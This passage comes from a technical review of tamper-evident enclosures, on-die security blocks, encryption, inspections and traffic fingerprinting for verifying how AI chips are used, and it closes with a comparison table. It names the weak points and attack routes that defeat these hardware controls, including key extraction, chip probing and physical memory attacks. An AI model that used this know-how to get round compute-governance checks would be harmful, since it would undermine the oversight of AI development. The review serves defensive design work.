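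The losses build up gradually, so the average loss over the three years would be smaller, about 5 percent of the rack's GPUs at the newer rate and 12 percent at the older one. The 5 percent loss is about what Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept if regulations required it.

A job that needed 64 GPUs would leave eight spares in each rack. At the newer rate, those spares would have about a 75% chance of lasting three years, but at the older rate they would run out after about 15 months.

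These estimates count only faults in the GPUs and their memory, and they assume that a failed GPU does not harm the others. A leak, a broken switch or a failed power supply could stop much more of the rack, so those parts would also need spares or have to sit outside the seal. Petrie and Aarne add that spares are easier to use in Nvidia's NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips form a grid. In a grid, data has to be routed around a failed chip.

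Sealing each tray, which holds four GPUs in an NVL72 rack, is a compromise. Between a third and two-thirds of the trays would have a failed GPU within three years. That is too many failed trays to leave in place, but a technician could pull out the whole tray and send it to the factory with its seal intact. The other three GPUs would go with it, so the operator would need spare trays.

A larger enclosure also exposes more GPUs to a single break-in, and Petrie and Aarne point out that its larger surface leaves more room for flaws.

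### Relying less on a seal

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by moving the protected functions to places that don't need a seal around the cooler.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the compute die. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and allows it only while the block has a valid license. To get a license, the block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority, which signs and returns it. The block then checks the signature. Each license grants a limited allowance that runs down with use and resets to zero when the chip loses power.

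To run the GPU without permission, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100 and add nothing to the heat path. The blocks store only a public key, so reading their contents would reveal no secrets.

Supporters of on-die protection argue that it is enough because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips. One participant in the *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU* thread writes that an attack too intricate to repeat on 10,000 chips wouldn't matter much. Jonathan H replies that people can already modify finished chips, and that a single modification costs less than many assume. But an attacker would have to make thousands of modifications to every chip to defeat Petrie's design.

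On-die blocks therefore look stronger than a seal for stopping large-scale unauthorized use. But they don't stop an intruder from extracting a GPU's identity key and putting it in a decoy, or from probing a running chip to get a model's data. The blocks also can't be added to existing accelerators. Petrie still lists secure enclosures among the defenses against physical tampering.

A second approach is to encrypt everything that leaves the chip. *SoK*, by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, reviews more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and finds that good security design could prevent most of them. If a chip encrypts its data and checks the identity of the parts it communicates with, an intruder gains nothing by tapping a wire on the board and has to attack the chip itself, where the features are a hundred to a million times smaller. *SoK* recommends starting with encryption, then adding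 tamper detection to cover what encryption can't protect or as a second layer of defense.

A designer who relied on encryption to protect the board would need to seal only the package, or only the compute die if the GPU also encrypted its memory. However, Harrison and colleagues note that encryption can't protect components such as power supplies and other analog circuits, which an intruder can manipulate to make a chip malfunction. They also accept that a system facing a hostile government needs protection against attacks on the chip. Owners of AI accelerators may include hostile governments, so the seal over the silicon, which is the hardest part to make, would still be necessary.

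Encryption also has to be done well. KU Leuven (2025) announced an attack on servers whose processors encrypt their memory. The attack requires physical access to the motherboard, which a maintenance worker might have. It leaves no trace, but a tamper-evident box around the server would at least show that someone had opened it.

Guards and inspectors could also provide some of the protection. The forum post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* considers keeping GPUs in something like a military base. An attacker could still steal them, but would need months to make them useful. The seal would only have to slow the attacker down, so designers could accept some flaws and let technicians open the box. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes a similar approach to model theft. It calls for guarded buildings with double-door entry points and shielded racks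 for the most sensitive systems, although the shielding is meant to block radio signals, not intruders.

This works when the site's owner wants the protection. It fails when the owner is the suspect, as in an agreement between rival countries, unless the other side can send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centers can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, however, argues that inspections can only be so thorough. Counting 100,000 GPUs is much easier than checking whether someone has altered ten of them.

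Inspectors could also monitor the data instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that records a short digital fingerprint of all traffic leaving a data center. The operator keeps the full data, and an inspector later picks fingerprints at random and asks the operator to reproduce them by running the same work again. If the declared work accounts for all of the computing time, no time was left for secret work. For 100,000 Hopper-generation GPUs, the operator would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

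Such a device would give off far less heat than a GPU, so it could go in the kind of enclosure that banks already use. But monitoring the network only works if the device intercepts nearly all communication. For this reason, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) examines how to block hidden routes for data in a data center whose owner may be cheating. Monitoring also checks only what has already happened, and it can't disable a GPU whose owner decides to leave the agreement.

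### What developers have shown so far

TamperSec is the company most directly concerned with this problem. According to a hiring notice that Jonathan H posted on the forum LessWrong, its enclosures prevent "nanometer modifications" to AI chips, which would stop intruders from stealing models or disabling on-chip controls. The new engineer would design parts including sensor layers and conductive traces. The notice contains no test results or explanation of how heat leaves the enclosure, so it is better evidence of the company's aims than of its product's performance.

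*AI Chip Enclosures*, a short plan for a startup, proposes wrapping AI chips in a layer that derives a key from its own physical properties. The plan claims that nobody could penetrate, remove or copy the layer without detection. It compares the layer to the seismometers that made it possible to verify a full ban on nuclear tests. It doesn't mention cooling, but a layer that fully enclosed a GPU would have to cross the path that heat takes out of the chip.

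The clearest experiment on real accelerators tested a way to respond to tampering. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes trials, mostly of small explosive charges in or near the heatsink of an Nvidia P100, a data-center GPU from 2016. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others left it intact, depending largely on where the charge was placed. The project had no sensor to detect tampering, and it leaves to future work a sealed heatsink and case that would be safe to ship and install.

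An explosive could injure technicians working in the building, so a false alarm would be dangerous as well as expensive. Petrie and Aarne describe a method without explosives, in which the chip contains thousands or millions of tiny one-way electrical switches and tampering permanently sets them to the wrong positions. The switches would take up no space in the cold plate, but only the chip's manufacturer could add them.

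Funding for this work is still small. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a total of $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full system, including a processor to check how the accelerator is used, would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop.

The enclosure could be one of the cheaper parts. One estimate for a basic tamper-evident version that fits existing data centers is 2 to 10 person-years of work, with deployment within one to three years. The work would start with seals, locks and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material, which outside experts would then try to defeat. An inspector would learn more from those tests than from another enclosure design, because *Open Problems* notes little evidence of how well tamper protection works in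 practice.

### The options compared

The temperatures in the table are for the 2,400-watt example GPU and leave out any change in coolant temperature. The figures for lost GPUs assume that nobody opens the rack for three years.

| Option | Added temperature | Openings and weak points | Effect on service | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film on the back of each die | 2–3 °C | Sides of the dies; circuit board | Cold plate comes off freely | Wire sensors exist in enclosures; nearly no chip has them on its back |
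| Sealed lid with a film inside | 2–3 °C if the package already has a lid; 16–20 °C if not | Circuit board | Cold plate comes off freely | Lids are common; no known test with sensors |
| Cold plate sealed at its rim | None | Top of the plate, unless it has a sensor; circuit board | GPU and plate replaced together | Concept |
| Box with hoses through the wall | None | Two 7 mm tubes; power and data | Whole box replaced | Low-power modules on sale; radio sensing in prototypes |
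| Box with a closed coolant loop | About 5 °C | Power and data | Whole box replaced; pump must last | Standard parts, but no known sealed version |
| Sealed tray | None with hoses; about 5 °C with an exchanger | Coolant, power and data | Four GPUs replaced together | Concept |
| Sealed rack with spares | None with hoses; about 5 °C with an exchanger | Two 6 cm pipes; power and network | Failed GPUs stay; 5–12 percent missing on average | Concept |
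| Security blocks on the die, no seal | None | Doesn't protect identity keys or data | None | Published design |
| Guarded site with inspections | None | Depends on guards and inspectors | Repairs need supervision | Usable now where the owner allows access |
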